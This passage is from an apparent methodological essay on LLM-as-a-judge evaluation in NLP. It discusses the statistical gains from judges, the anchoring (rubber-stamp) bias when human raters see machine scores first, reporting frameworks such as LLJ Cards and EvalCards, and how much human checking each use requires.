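The assumption about difficulty is the most doubtful for NLP. Checking whether a summary contains a wrong date is easier than writing the summary, and a judge given the correct answer may be right far more often than the system it judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges, which had correct answers for comparison, were right 96.5% of the time. But nothing suggests that rating a story's likability is much easier for a model than writing a likable story.

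The theorem also doesn't cover a comparison between two equally good systems, since each wins only half the time and even a mediocre judge is right more often than that. But the formula behind the table still applies. If the judge agrees with people on 85% of the comparisons and doesn't favor either system, the correlation is 0.70 and the judge at most doubles the effective number of human verdicts. At 75% agreement, it adds at most a third.

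These results partly answer the objection about cost. People have to rate some texts from each system, but a good judge can reduce the number they rate by half or more. A judge with a correlation of 0.4 saves so few ratings that a team might as well spend the time recruiting a few more raters.

### Checkers who see the judge's score first

Teams often collect the human ratings by showing people the judge's scores and asking them to correct mistakes. This is quicker than rating from scratch, but Agudo and colleagues found that people who see a verdict first tend to approve it. Dietz and colleagues call this the rubber-stamp effect. It comes from anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have already seen, and it gets worse when they are overworked or short of time.

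Anchored ratings are especially harmful to the methods described above. Suppose the true mean in the worked example is 3.75, but the raters see the judge's score first and move halfway towards it. The average difference shrinks from 0.35 to about 0.18, and the standard deviation of the differences falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The corrected mean becomes 3.93 with a margin of 0.05, which is narrower than the margin from independent ratings but excludes the true mean. A judge would also pass the alternative annotator test more easily, because the raters would have partly copied its scores.

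Some teams then put the corrected scores into the judge's prompt as examples. Dietz points out that this feeds the bias back into the judge. Later comparisons with anchored raters would show even better agreement, and the team might conclude that it no longer needed raters.

This makes one result from TREC hard to interpret. When Upadhyay and colleagues had assessors correct an LLM's relevance grades, they saw no obvious benefit over the LLM alone. The LLM's grades may have been good enough to need little correction, or the assessors may have accepted grades they would not have given on their own. Only independent grades for the same passages could show which explanation is right.

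The remedy is to have people rate the sample before they see any machine scores. Comparing their ratings with the judge's afterwards may reveal something they overlooked, but the team should keep the original ratings for the statistics. Even independent raters can be inconsistent. Dietz cites Shankar and colleagues, who found that people change their criteria as they rate, and that some criteria depend on the outputs they see. For example, a rater who first notices an invented quotation in text 40 may have let a similar one pass in text 10.

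A pilot can reduce this problem. Raters discuss a few dozen texts, settle the criteria, and then rate new texts for the study itself. Dietz's lists of essential points avoid the need to sum up a long answer in one number, but they are less useful for fluency or enjoyment, which have no such points.

### What papers should report

Readers can only judge such a procedure if the paper describes it. *LLJ Cards*, which Chehbouni and colleagues published in September 2026, is the most detailed guide for LLM judges. Its 45 questions fall under five headings:

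- **Context** covers what the evaluation is for, who will use it and which groups it may affect.
- **Evaluation criteria** covers the quality being measured, its definition, where the definition comes from and what it leaves out.
- **Prototyping** is the equivalent of a pilot. The team tests the judge on a random sample plus deliberately hard cases, and reports which models and prompts it tried and how they did.
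- **The pipeline** is the final set-up, including the model's version and size, the date of access, the sampling settings, the full prompt, and how the team turned replies into scores.
- **Evaluation** covers how the team checked the scores, results for separate groups of texts, and the harm that wrong scores could do.

Reporting the prompts a team tried and rejected is probably the most useful of these suggestions. If a team tries ten prompts and reports only the one that agrees best with people, readers will overestimate how reliable the judge is unless they know about the other nine.

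However, Chehbouni and colleagues set no standard for how good a judge has to be. They say this depends on the task, and that even moderate agreement may be acceptable if it matches the state of the art or suits the purpose. Matching the state of the art is a poor reason to trust a judge when the best available judge is bad. A team could answer all 45 questions honestly and still use a judge that can't distinguish between the team's systems. Chehbouni and colleagues also haven't tested whether papers that use the cards have better evaluations.

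*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on how researchers report evaluations and proposes a much shorter form for reporting a model's benchmark results. For every score, the form gives the benchmark, the metric and the kind of prompt. Unlike *LLJ Cards*, it also calls for a named team to answer challenges to the results. But it has no field for an LLM judge. The example card for OLMo 2, an open model, lists a win rate of 29.1 on AlpacaEval 2 without naming the LLM judge that the benchmark uses.

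| | Subject | Comparison of judge and people | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLJ Cards* | Any use of an LLM judge | Yes, as one of several checks | None |
| Calderon and colleagues | Replacing raters with an LLM | Yes, with details of the raters and their agreement | The LLM beats at least half of the raters |
| *EvalCards* | Results of one general-purpose model | No field for it | None |
| ACL checklist, questions on annotators | Instructions, recruitment, pay, consent and ethics review | No | None |

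The ACL's questions on annotators are the only ones in the table that come from a conference organiser. A team that hires three raters to check its judge has more to disclose under these questions than a team that doesn't check its judge. Conferences could correct this by also asking how the team compared the judge with people for the task and what it found.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* includes a checklist that both authors and reviewers can use. It recommends that papers document the raters' language skills, their expertise, and the population they represent. Of the 33 papers it reviewed, 15 used judges from only one model family, so reviewers could also easily request a comparison with a second family.

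### Conditions for each use

How much an LLM judge needs to be checked against human ratings depends on what happens if it's wrong. During development, a mistake may waste a week's work, so a quick check is enough. For a paper's main claim, researchers need enough human ratings to correct the judge's average score for every system.

Reference data, which researchers use to test other evaluation methods, require the most care because each rating matters. Dietz and colleagues cite Mehri and Eskenazi's study of conversational systems, in which the automatic and human rankings of the systems could match perfectly while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61. An LLM can help build reference data but shouldn't replace human raters.

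The development sample size in this table is a rule of thumb. The other conditions follow from the methods above and the earlier evidence on related judges and on choosing raters.

| | Development | A paper's main claim | Reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | About 50 texts, and again after a change of task, prompt or judge | A random sample from every system, large enough for the margin that the claim needs | Several qualified people for every text |
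| What the judge does | Scores all the texts | Scores all the texts, and the human sample corrects its averages | Adds a separate rating, or looks for points that people have written down |
| Evidence that the judge is good enough | It notices planted errors and prefers clearly better versions | The corrected difference between systems is larger than its margin | It passes an annotator test against experts for each quality and language |
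| Choice of judge | Any, but the team should not rely on it alone if it also trains on the scores | A model from a family that none of the systems uses, stored if possible | The same, and not a model that others will test on the data |
| When raters see the judge's scores | After rating | After rating | After rating |
| When to use people alone | Hardly ever | The judge correlates with people at less than about 0.5, or the sample would cover most of the texts | The quality consists of readers' reactions |
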